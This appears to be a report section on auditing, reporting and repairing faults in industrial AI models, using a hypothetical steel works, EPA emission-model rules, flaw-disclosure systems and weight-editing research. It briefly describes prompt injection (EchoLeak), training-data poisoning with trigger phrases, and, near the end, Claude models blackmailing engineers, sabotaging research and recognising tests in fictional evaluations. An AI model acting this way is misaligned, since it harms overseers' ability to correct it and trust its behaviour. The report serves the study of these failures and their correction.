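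Some models have no true value against which to check their output. Nobody measures the ideal air setting for the furnace, so the engineers cannot calculate the burner network's error directly. They can measure the oxygen left in the exhaust and the temperature of the steel leaving the furnace, and count how often operators override the network. These measurements show whether the furnace is running well, but engineers cannot easily use them to distinguish the effects of a bad network from those of a worn burner or an operator's helpful intervention.

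True values also tend to be missing when they matter most. Si and colleagues report that emission models perform badly during start-up and shutdown, which is also when staff are too busy to take extra samples.

Staff also have to review the results. Forbes and colleagues recommend that front-line staff check daily or weekly whether controllers are on and whether they are stuck at their limits, and that specialists examine the models monthly or quarterly. At Saudi Aramco, a small central team does the specialist work for more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities.

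### The US rule for emission models

Most of this is voluntary, but emission models are an exception because regulators rely on their numbers. Engineers developed the first such model in 1973, according to Si and colleagues. One supplier estimated that US plants had installed more than 300 for reporting or backup under one part of the federal rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) sets out how an owner must test one. It covers models installed after 24 April 2009 that owners use to show compliance with certain federal limits. Suppose the steel works is in the United States and reports its NOx with such a model.

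Before the first test, the plant must list the model's inputs, normally at least three, and give a minimum and maximum for each. These ranges form the operating envelope. The plant must support them with data or calculations; otherwise, the model is valid only for the range that occurs during the test. Estimates made outside the envelope do not count towards compliance, and the system must alert the operator when a reading leaves it. EPA classes a sensor as defective if it reads outside the envelope, even if it works perfectly. The plant may use the model only with fuels and other conditions that the tests or the training covered.

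To certify the model, a test team measures the stack gas with an approved reference method while the furnace runs at low, medium and high load. The team does three runs at each load if the plant uses the model only to report excess emissions, and nine at each load (27 in all) if the plant uses it to show continual compliance. In the second case, the model must also pass further statistical tests, including a test for bias and one that requires a correlation of at least 0.8 between estimates and measurements.

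After certification, the works must check every input sensor at least once a day. It can compare duplicate sensors, run a small model that cross-checks the readings, or spot-check them against a known condition. Some systems fill in a substitute value when a sensor fails, but the owner needs EPA's approval to use it. If technicians replace a critical sensor with one that has a different output or scale, the works must repeat the yearly accuracy test, which would catch the probe with the wider range.

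Each quarter, except the one with the yearly test, the operator compares the model with a portable analyser or the reference method in at least three half-hour runs. The averages may differ by no more than 10 per cent at concentrations above 100 ppm, 20 per cent at lower concentrations, and 2 ppm at the lowest. If the model passes a full year of quarterly audits and the next yearly test, it needs only one mid-year audit in the second year, and the operator can keep this schedule until the model fails an audit or test.

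The yearly test needs at least nine runs at the normal load. For each run, the works subtracts the model's estimate from the reference measurement. It then calculates

confidence term = t × (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √n

relative accuracy = (mean difference + confidence term) ÷ (mean reference value) × 100%

where n is the number of runs, t comes from a table in the rule, and the mean difference counts as positive. The confidence term allows for the possibility that nine runs happened to flatter the model. A lower percentage is better.

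Suppose the reference method averages 120 ppm over nine runs, the model reads 6 ppm low on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 ppm. For nine runs t is 2.306, so the confidence term is 2.306 × 4 ÷ 3 = 3.07 ppm. Relative accuracy is (6 + 3.07) ÷ 120 = 7.6 per cent, so the model passes the 10 per cent limit.

The same result would fail the bias test used to certify a model for continual compliance. The mean difference, 6, is greater than the confidence term, 3.07, so the error is too consistent to be chance. The works would have to multiply future estimates by a correction factor, here 120 ÷ 114, or about 1.05. But the rule's text does not require the statistical tests in the yearly audit, although its summary table lists bias correction among the continuing checks. An owner who follows the text could under-report NOx by 5 per cent for years and pass every audit.

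If the mean difference grows to 9.5 ppm, relative accuracy becomes (9.5 + 3.07) ÷ 120 = 10.5 per cent, and the model fails. With this much scatter, the model can read up to 8.9 ppm low on average and still pass. The quarterly audit has no confidence term, so a model could pass it with an average error of up to 12 ppm.

These figures assume that the furnace emits at least half of its legal limit. If it emits less, the works divides by the limit instead. With a limit of 300 ppm, the model that reads 9.5 ppm low scores 4.2 per cent and passes easily. EPA tolerates larger errors when emissions are far below the limit. This is sensible for enforcement but makes the percentage a poor measure of drift, so engineers should also keep the raw differences.

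A model must go through the whole certification again if it fails an audit or if its plant changes in a way that could significantly alter emissions, such as a process modification or an ageing turbine. The owner would have 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever ended first, to recertify the model. An owner who certified a model at 80 to 100 per cent of capacity and wants to run the plant at 50 per cent must also test the model in the new range.

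Suppliers and owners objected to parts of the rule. EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), the notice that introduced it, summarises their comments. Three commenters wanted to drop the quarterly audits, one of them because the models were inherently reliable. EPA replied that it knew of no data showing that the models stay accurate over long periods by themselves. Others objected to the 10 per cent limit because ordinary gas analysers were allowed 20 per cent. EPA answered that the older limit reflected 1970s technology, and that test data showed the great majority of existing models could repeatedly meet 10 per cent.

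EPA was right to keep the audits, which take less than eight hours of measurement a year (nine 21-minute runs and three 90-minute quarterly audits). Between audits, the works relies on the envelope and the sensor checks, and neither would detect a worn burner that emits more NOx at the same sensor readings. Still, the rule works equally well for a linear formula and a neural network, because the testers don't need to understand the weights. The works could adopt the envelope and the daily sensor check for its burner network without waiting for a regulator to require them.

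### Why a language model cannot have the same audit

An emission audit averages the differences between a model's predictions and instrument measurements, and applies a 10 per cent limit. This does not work for the furnace's language model, because no instrument can measure the correct answer when an operator asks why a burner keeps going out. Questions also have no minimum and maximum, so a range check is not possible either. Software can flag a question that looks unlike earlier ones, but it may flag an easy question that is worded strangely and miss a dangerous one that is worded plainly.

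The works can put its stored test questions to the model every week and compare the answers with the approved ones. This would reveal many of the supplier's changes to the model, but not a change in the plant. If the works replaces the burners and nobody updates the manual or the approved answers, the model's answers can all match the approved ones while giving instructions for equipment that is no longer there.

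A burner engineer can grade a random sample of the model's real answers against the current equipment, although engineers make mistakes and disagree with each other more than gas analysers do. The sample also has to be large. If the engineer grades 50 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that fewer than one answer in 100 is wrong, the engineer would have to grade about 300 and find no errors.

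## Finding and reporting misbehaviour after installation

Weekly tests and graded samples find a fault only if something in them triggers it, so a fault can stay hidden for years. When someone finds one, the news has to reach every plant that runs the same model, through channels built for reporting software flaws.

### Faults that were there from the start

The burner network that cuts the air too far in a nearly empty furnace has the simplest kind of hidden fault, a wrong output for a combination of inputs that nobody tested. Testing just a high and a low value of each of its 38 inputs would require about 275 billion combinations. A computer could run them all, but nobody could say what the right air setting was for each one. CISA and its partners note that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in industrial data.

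Such a fault can go unnoticed despite heavy use. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, learned from millions of games against itself. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described an opponent that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games, mostly by getting it to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones. A strong amateur then learned the method and beat similar programs without a computer's help.

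A model may also learn a shortcut. If the steel works has always heated its thickest steel in winter, the network may treat cold incoming air as a sign of thick steel and add gas. This works until the schedule changes and thin steel arrives in January. John Zech and colleagues found a similar shortcut in 2018. Their network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital an image came from, and one hospital in the training data had far more pneumonia than the other. The network often did worse on images from a hospital outside its training data.

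Someone may have planted the fault. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in a language model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The largest model they tested had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but corrupting it took no more documents. The experiment does not show that more dangerous behaviour is as easy to plant, but ordinary tests would miss either kind of fault because testers would not know which phrase to type.

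A language model may also be open to prompt injection. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak. An outsider could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a company's data by sending one email with hidden instructions, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Advice that is right in most settings can be dangerous in an unusual one. In August 2025 doctors in Seattle described a man who had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital paranoid and later hallucinated. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it named bromide and gave no specific health warning. A furnace assistant could make the same kind of mistake by quoting the normal lighting procedure to an operator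 whose furnace is full of unburnt gas.

### One fault across 2,000 sites

Suppose a supplier has installed the same burner model in 2,000 furnaces, where it makes 1,000 decisions a day per furnace, and a fault spoils one decision in 10 million. Across all the furnaces, the model makes 2 million decisions a day, so the fault appears about once every five days. In any one furnace, it appears about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years.

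The fault appears about 73 times a year. If it occurs at random, about 70 sites see it once and only one or two see it twice. Nearly every operator who encounters it has one odd event with several possible explanations and no second case to compare it with.

A plant could not find the fault by running the model and watching, either. It would need about 30 million decisions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault once, which would take one site 82 years and the whole fleet 15 days. The fleet has this advantage only if somebody collects reports from all the sites. The table assumes that the supplier starts to investigate after three similar reports.

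| Share of occurrences that operators report | Average wait for the third report | Times the fault has appeared by then |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 days | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 months | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 years | 300 |

Real faults depend on operating conditions, so their average rate is a poor guide to how many will occur in the worst week. The burner fault would never occur at a site that always runs full, but it might occur every month at one that often runs nearly empty. In a recession many mills run half-empty at once, so a fault that had been appearing every five days could appear at dozens of sites in one week.

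### How a discovery travels, and where it stops

Suppose a university researcher discovers that the open-weight base model in three of the steel works' products misreads tables of gas pressures.

A researcher who finds a flaw in an installed model first needs somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36 per cent had no channel for reports and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Even the policies that mentioned AI flaws were mainly about security. Prompt injection was in scope in 71 per cent of cases, but hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood, was in scope in only 17 per cent. A misread table is closer to a hallucination, so the researcher's report may be out of scope.

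A developer that accepts the report may still be unable to reproduce the fault. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the reporter had accessed it, and developers said they need both. A developer that tests the wrong version may see nothing wrong and close the case. The paper also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

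The next step is to warn the equipment suppliers. The developer of an open-weight model does not know who has downloaded it, so it can only publish a notice and hope that the three suppliers realise their products are affected. Ordinary software has the same problem. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main system for naming software flaws, gives each flaw a number. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum where a Red Hat speaker said that inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. A CISA speaker added that overloaded suppliers may struggle to check reports in time, and that it can be unclear who is responsible for a component its makers have abandoned.

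A supplier's warning may go to the integrator, the contractor that assembled the products into a working system. If the integrator's contract ended in 2031, the integrator may not pass the warning on.

A plant that receives a warning about a flawed base model still has to know whether it runs that model. A complete bill of materials would list the models in use. However, *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for signed inventories of AI systems, points out that CycloneDX, a standard format for such bills, can attach a flaw to a component but does not show which models depend on that component. The plant could therefore have a list of its models and a list of known flaws and still need an engineer to match them.

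When an operator discovers a fault, the report has to go in the opposite direction, from the works to the supplier, and often it is never sent. For example, an operator sees a smoky flame and switches to the fallback controller, the flame clears, and the shift log records "burner trouble". Unless somebody saves the 38 readings from that minute, the supplier can't reproduce the fault. The works may also hesitate to send the readings because they are confidential.

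*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a 2023 workshop report, says AI flaws attract so much attention that companies have a strong incentive to keep quiet about them and may underinvest in looking for them.

### Why flaw numbers and severity scores fit models badly

A CVE record describes a flaw and lists the affected products, usually with a range of versions. This suits a fault that one version of a program introduced and a later version corrects. The burner network's supplier could identify the faulty weights exactly by their hash, even though there is no faulty line of code. Identifying the affected versions of a base model is harder, because every company that has trained it further has different weights, and only testing can show which versions still have the fault.

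Failures that occur by chance are hard to confirm. If a language model misreads a table once in 100 attempts, an engineer who tries 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Severity depends on what the model controls. If it misreads a gas pressure, an operator who checks the figure against the page loses a minute, but software that uses the figure to set a valve could damage the furnace. The usual severity scores run from 0 to 10 and largely measure the effect on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A single score for the base model would overstate the danger at a plant where an operator checks the figure, or understate it at one where software acts on it. Dragos found that a quarter of industrial scores were wrong, which suggests that scoring is difficult even for ordinary software.

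NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should not normally have CVE numbers. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability has to break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA says that a model fooled by an attacker is still working as trained, and that the flaw lies in the software that let the attacker reach it. The company allows one possible exception, for deliberately poisoned weights. EchoLeak fits this view, since its number, CVE-2025-32711, belongs to Microsoft's Copilot. A CVE working group on AI also thinks that most problems arise in applications, according to the October 2025 minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group had drafted a playbook on when an AI flaw should get a number.

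NVIDIA is right about weaknesses that all models share, because owners would learn nothing new from a separate CVE number for each model. But the burner fault is specific to one set of weights, and a number would help 2,000 owners find out whether they have it. CVE policy excludes the fault because it endangers the furnace without breaching anyone's security. Plants need a way to number such faults, whether or not the CVE Program provides it.

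So far, few CVE records concern attacks on AI. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57 per cent were relevant to AI, and two-thirds of those described ordinary flaws in the surrounding software. Roughly 670 records, or 0.52 per cent of the total, described attacks on the AI itself.

### Errors in the industrial flaw records

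The CVE system also makes mistakes with the industrial devices it was meant to cover. *Catch Me If You Can* (Thomas, Gardiner and colleagues, 2020) examined 207 flaws with CVE numbers in Siemens devices and could date 165 of them. On average, 1,897 days (5.2 years) passed between the release of an affected product and the publication of the flaw. Many flaws affected several products with different release dates, so the average is 3.8 years when counted from the latest release and 6.6 years from the earliest. The longest gap was 8,152 days, more than 22 years.

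These figures include the time Siemens needed to investigate each report, so someone may have discovered the flaw well before the period ended. Serious flaws did not surface sooner than minor ones. The correlation between a flaw's age and its severity was practically zero (−0.024).

Many plants rely on software that compares their inventory with the product list in each record. Thomas and colleagues found that this list matched the written description in only 143 of the 207 records, or 69 per cent. In 34 records the list left out affected products. One description named 64 devices, but the list had 46, so owners of the other 18 would have received no automatic alert. Small errors in names had the same effect. Thirty-one records called one Siemens controller "et200s" and four called it "et_200s", while two records misspelled Honeywell as "Honeweyll".

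Thomas and colleagues chose Siemens because it had the most records, which they attribute partly to its market share and its greater effort to report flaws. Other manufacturers' records could be better or worse. The errors in the lists are especially concerning for embedded models, because a product's name may look nothing like its base model's name.

### Databases and reporting schemes for AI

Separate databases collect reports of harm that AI has caused or nearly caused. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically. By early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

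These databases are of little use to a furnace engineer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. Journalists don't cover faults such as a flame that smokes for four minutes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) lists synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health among the monitor's themes. A study of Indian telecommunications, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), likewise attributes underreporting in critical infrastructure to voluntary, general-purpose databases.

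The more technical collections are small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Vulnerability Database listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and did not cover faults that arise in operation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of failures by AI agents. For 390 of them, public sources did not show whether any safeguard had worked, which is what operators of other plants would most want to know. The paper warns that the registry's counts cannot show how often agents fail.

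FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, addresses some of these problems. It accepts any kind of flaw, including one that involves no attacker, and requires only six answers. The reporter can then send the same machine-readable report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the form, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They also leave for future work the problem of flaws that pass from a base model into its fine-tuned versions, which the steel works' three products may have.

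The US government's schemes focus on security. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a voluntary process for sharing AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes plans for a permanent centre where companies and agencies would exchange such reports, but a CISA official said there was no timeline for creating it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to help collect and rank software flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. The burner fault would fit poorly into any of these schemes. Some laws require developers to report AI incidents to the authorities, but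 only the most serious ones, according to TIME.

### What to ask of a supplier

The joint guidance of December 2025 asks AI vendors to disclose any "indication" of improper advice or inappropriate action. This is a low threshold, because a vendor would have to warn its customers before it had proved the fault or found the cause. However, the guidance is voluntary and does not define improper advice or set a deadline. An owner who wants such warnings should require them in the contract.

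The contract should name a role at the works, rather than a person, to receive fault notices, since an engineer may have left by the time one arrives. Each notice should give the hash of the affected weights, the conditions that trigger the fault and how often other sites have seen it. The supplier should also pass on warnings from the developer of the base model. The works should save the readings around every unexplained event and send them to the supplier, which can recognise a pattern across 2,000 furnaces only if their owners report what they see.

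Software suppliers often keep a flaw secret until they have a patch, so that attackers cannot use it first. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that this practice is hard to apply to AI flaws that nobody can patch. The supplier has little reason to delay reporting the burner fault, because an outsider who reads the notice still cannot empty the furnace. The correction may take a year, but once the notice arrives, operators can switch to the fallback controller whenever two burners are off and the furnace is nearly empty.

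## Correcting a model's behaviour

Switching to the fallback controller keeps the furnace running, but the burner network is still faulty. The table lists the available corrections, starting with the one that changes least. The times are rough estimates for the imaginary steel works and exclude testing and approval, which often take longer than the correction itself.

| Correction | What the engineers need | Work before testing | Computer | Possible without an outside connection? |
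|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rule or filter | A trigger that software can recognise, and a safe response | Hours | The plant server | Yes |
| Changed prompt | Questions the model gets wrong, and the stored test questions | Hours | The one that runs the model | Yes, for an on-site model |
| Recalibration | Estimates paired with measurements | Days, mostly measuring | Any | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, old training examples and new correct ones | Weeks, mostly collecting examples | A desktop for the burner network, a graphics processor for a language model | Yes, with the right computer |
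| Direct editing of weights | The weights, the faulty inputs with correct outputs, and cases to protect | Days | As for fine-tuning | Yes, if someone on site has the skill |
| Full retraining | The whole training archive and the training program | Weeks | A desktop for the burner network, a data centre for a language model | Burner network only |
| Replacement | A new model, usually with new inputs and software | Months | Depends on the model | Yes, if staff carry the files in |

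### Corrections that leave the weights alone

For the burner fault, an engineer could add a rule to the program around the network that keeps the air setting at 46 per cent or higher while two burners are off and the furnace is less than a tenth full. The rule has no effect under other conditions. However, the engineer has to know what triggers the fault, and the rule should phase in gradually because the air setting could otherwise jump when the load crosses one tenth. Over 20 years the network might accumulate 40 such rules, written by people who have left, and some may conflict.

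A filter on the furnace assistant could block every answer that contains the word "relighting", but it would also block harmless answers and miss one that tells the operator to "start the burners again".

Changing the prompt is nearly as quick. If the assistant misreads tables of gas pressures, an engineer can add an instruction to quote the column heading with each figure. But the instruction is included with every question, so it may change answers that have nothing to do with gas, and the model may not always follow it. The engineer should rerun the stored questions after each change, and again when the supplier replaces the model.

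Recalibration adjusts a model's output with a simple formula. If the emission model reads 6 ppm low, engineers can add 6 ppm to every estimate. This works well if the error is the same everywhere. If the model reads 6 ppm low at full load but 4 ppm high at low load, adding 6 ppm leaves it 10 ppm too high at low load. Engineers therefore need measurements across the whole operating envelope before they choose the formula.

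### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune the burner network, the engineers start from its current weights and continue training on examples of the correct behaviour. Their records contain few examples of a nearly empty furnace, so operators may have to run the furnace in that state by hand for several shifts while someone records which air settings give a clean flame. The engineers mix these examples with older ones, train in small steps, and stop when the network handles the faulty cases correctly or starts to do worse on the others.

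The computing itself can be very quick. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), fine-tuning took 0.6 seconds per run to remove faults that researchers had planted in small medical networks. Language models take longer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports attempts that each took about half an hour on one data-centre graphics processor.

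The main risk is that correcting a model's errors makes it less accurate on inputs it used to handle well. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on BERT and DistilBERT, two older language models that sort texts into categories. Each of its four experiments used 47 to 108 texts that a model had misclassified. Fine-tuning every layer corrected all of these errors, but accuracy on other texts fell from between 98 and 99 per cent to between 81 and 94 per cent. A gentler method, LoRA, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It kept accuracy on other texts at 97 per cent or more but corrected only 46 to 92 per cent of the errors.

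### Provable repair

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by trial and error. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) instead calculates the smallest change to one layer that corrects every input on a list.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the last layer of the burner network receives only two internal signals, A and B, and calculates

air setting = 20 × A + 10 × B

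In the nearly empty furnace A is 1 and B is 2, so the setting is 40 per cent, but a clean flame needs at least 46. In a full furnace A is 3 and B is 1, which gives 70, and the engineers want that to move by no more than 1 point. If a and b are the changes to the two weights, the requirements are

a + 2b ≥ 6

−1 ≤ 3a + b ≤ 1

This is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. The smallest total change is a = −0.8 and b = 3.4, so the new weights are 19.2 and 13.4.

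| Furnace | A | B | Air before | Requirement | Air after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty, two burners off | 1 | 2 | 40 | At least 46 | 46 |
| Full | 3 | 1 | 70 | 69 to 71 | 71 |
| Half full, one burner off | 1 | 4 | 60 | Not on the list | 72.8 |

The repair meets both requirements exactly, but it also adds almost 13 points of air when the furnace is half full, a condition that nobody listed. If the engineers add that condition to the list and let its setting move by only 1 point, no pair of changes meets all the requirements, and the software can prove it. They would have to relax a requirement or try another layer.

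Earlier layers are harder to repair. In many networks a unit outputs zero until its input becomes positive, so changing one weight can alter a signal and also switch other units on or off, which makes the equations nonlinear. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. The original determines which units are on, and the repair changes weights only in the other copy. The output then changes linearly with the weights in any single layer, so the repair can be calculated as it was for the last layer. The plant needs software that can run both copies, unless the repair affects only the last layer.

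The method guarantees that every listed input meets its requirement and that no smaller change to that layer would achieve this. It can also cover infinitely many inputs, because the output of such a network follows a straight line or flat surface within each region where no unit switches. If the corners of a region meet the requirement, so does everything between them. For a network of 13,350 weights, the software could handle flat slices in which two quantities vary. The burner network has 38 inputs, so the engineers could prove a repair correct for every combination of furnace load and gas pressure only while the other 36 readings stayed fixed.

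The guarantee does not cover inputs off the list. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore measured how much accuracy three networks lost elsewhere.

| Network's task | Weights | Loss from provable repair | Loss from fine-tuning | Time for provable repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,350 | None | 11.9 points | 21 seconds |
| Reading handwritten digits | 88,010 | 2.4 points | 3.2 to 31.4 points | 11 minutes |
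| Recognising photographs | 727,626 | 5.3 points | 13.4 to 15.4 points | 8½ minutes |

The aircraft network is the closest in size to the burner network. After the repair, it was still right on all 5,466 test inputs it had got right before. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 similar faults that were not on the list. The method could repair only the last layer. For the digits, the better of two fine-tuning settings corrected more of the similar faults than provable repair did and took less than two seconds. An engineer willing to try several settings may therefore do well without the guarantee.

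### Newer repairs and their limits

WARP, Hsu and colleagues' method, extends provable repair to much larger models, such as BERT, with about 110 million weights, and DistilBERT, with about 66 million. The repair changes only one layer, which has 590,000 weights. The engineer lists the texts the model gets wrong and those whose results the repair should protect. The program then solves a series of approximate problems, checking the real model after each one, until it has corrected every error on the first list.

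WARP corrected all the faulty texts and kept all the protected ones right. But after the repair, the model misjudged between 7 and 16 per cent of the other test texts, all of which it had judged correctly just before. When Hsu and colleagues left out the protected list, accuracy on other texts fell almost to zero. A plant that repairs a model this way should put far more work into the protected list than into the list of faults.

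Each decision the burner network makes changes the furnace and therefore the network's next readings, so a repair could be right for every listed reading and still lead the furnace step by step into a dangerous state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses this by calculating which states the controller and plant could reach together, then adding a small patch to the controller where they could leave the safe range. The calculation takes a lot of computing power when it covers long periods or many changing quantities, and both conditions generally apply to a furnace.

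AI models can now make such repairs. In the medical experiment, a language model edited the weights directly and removed all 16 planted faults. Tests found no new errors in 14 of the repairs, and a search of about 20 million more inputs per repair found none in 12. A simpler program, which the researchers had told exactly which rule was broken, also fixed all 18 networks it tried, but it introduced new errors in 6 of them, including errors on 5,074 inputs in one network.

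Some of the language model's edits used weights of 100,000 or more, and all of these failed in 16-bit arithmetic because the common 16-bit format cannot hold a number above 65,504. One repaired network then got almost half of its decisions wrong, and the errors were on the unsafe side. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a related hazard in repair tools that search among continuous values and round the result afterwards. The steel works should therefore test a repair on the device that will run it, or at least in the same number format.

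Engineers can also leave the faulty network unchanged and add a patch network beside it, which *PRUNE* (2025) lists as one of the main types of repair. *PRUNE* also notes that retraining may be impossible when the company that supplied the network keeps the training data private. A plant that buys its burner model may be in this position.

Provable repair is now practical for small control networks whose faults an engineer can describe exactly, but it is much less developed for language models. BERT chooses among a few categories, and Hsu and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work.

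### Editing what a language model knows

Suppose an on-site assistant misstates the normal gas pressure for burner 3. Certain layers of a language model work somewhat like a table of facts. When a pattern such as "burner 3, normal pressure" enters one of these layers, the layer adds information that leads to the answer. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT find that pattern, calculate what the layer would have to add to produce the right answer, and change the weights in a way designed to disturb other patterns as little as possible. None of these methods comes with a formal guarantee.

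The damage can build up over successive edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares methods on Llama 3, an open-weight model, using the edited questions, rewordings of them and unrelated questions. After 7,000 edits, MEMIT scored zero on all three and a newer method, AlphaEdit, scored 2 per cent or less. GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate memory and leaves the weights unchanged, answered every edited question correctly but only 31 per cent of the rewordings. *MEMOIR*'s own method scored 92 per cent on edited questions, 85 per cent on rewordings and 99 per cent on unrelated questions. After 15,000 edits, its scores were 87, 78 and 98 per cent.

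*HiEdit* (2026) shows examples in which its method still gives correct answers after 20,000 edits, while older methods produce nonsense or lose their earliest corrections. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the success of recent methods to a shared step that rescales each edit using running statistics from the previous ones. This step can even let early edits help later ones succeed, and performance collapses at once without it.

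These totals exceed the 300 edits that a plant would make at one a month for 25 years. However, the test questions are mostly trivia, such as which river a ferry crosses, whereas a plant would keep editing facts about the same furnace. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which studies edits to the same subject, reports that performance declines much sooner. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, its method's overall score fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 successive edits to 59.2 per cent after 40. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) finds that existing methods still either do little more than memorise facts or fail to stop the model deteriorating.

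For most plant facts, correcting the manual page that the assistant retrieves is better than editing the model's weights. Anyone can read and check the page, and the correction still works after the supplier replaces the model, whereas a weight edit is lost. Weight editing makes more sense when the model keeps giving a wrong answer it learned in training, even after the correct page is retrieved.

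### Retraining, replacement and newly wrong cases

Full retraining starts from random weights and uses the whole archive plus the new examples. It suits a burner network that has drifted under many conditions or has had too many small repairs. Replacement may also change the inputs, the software and the kind of model. Either way, any output can change, even if the new model is better on average.

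Suppose the works also has a camera model that judges a million times a year whether a flame is healthy. The old version is wrong 4 per cent of the time and its replacement 3 per cent, so yearly errors fall from 40,000 to 30,000. The replacement corrects 25,000 of the old errors, but it gets 15,000 cases wrong that the old model got right. These new errors come to about 41 a day and make up half of the replacement's errors.

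Operators may know that the old model misjudges flames when the evening sun reaches the camera, and ignore it then. They have no such habit for the new errors. The drop from 4 to 3 per cent doesn't reveal how many there are, because the same figures could hide anything from none to 30,000. Engineers have to run both models on the same cases, then calculate

newly wrong rate = newly wrong cases ÷ all cases

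which is 1.5 per cent here. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines this measure, which researchers call the negative flip rate, and its title is now the general name for training that reduces it along with ordinary errors. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applies the measure to a new model that has simply had more training data than the old one. That would be the case if the works retrained its burner network every few years.

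The share of correct outputs that become wrong after a repair varies widely between experiments. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned the aircraft network, 650 of 5,466 correct outputs (11.9 per cent) became wrong; with provable repair, none did. For WARP, the rate on unprotected texts was 7 to 16 per cent. These rates are somewhat higher than a test on all cases would give, because the tests included only cases the model had handled correctly beforehand.

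The simplest way to reduce the number of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is to train the new model to imitate the old one. This also copies the old model's errors, so the engineers should give more weight to imitation where the old model was right. They can also train several networks separately and average their outputs, since the networks rarely share idiosyncratic errors. Running several networks takes more computation, and *ELODI* (2022) describes a way to train a single network intended to provide the same benefit.

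*ELODI* also notes that newly wrong cases include confident mistakes, so sending uncertain judgements to an operator won't catch them all. An update can also make a correct answer more fragile. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs on which the old model withstands small disturbances and the new one does not. The new camera model might judge a flame correctly through a clean lens but not through a slightly dusty one, and a comparison on clean images would miss this.

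### When corrective training carries over

Even if training corrects a fault in every example, the fault may remain in situations that look different. The best-documented cases involve language models, such as Claude models that blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes attempts to train such behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

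In one study, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a temptation very similar to the one in the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the largest set of examples resembling the test, with a 28th of the text. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a separate audit.

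Training a model on cases that resemble a test can hide misbehaviour in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases resembling a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher says Sonnet 4.5 had also learned to recognise when someone was testing it.

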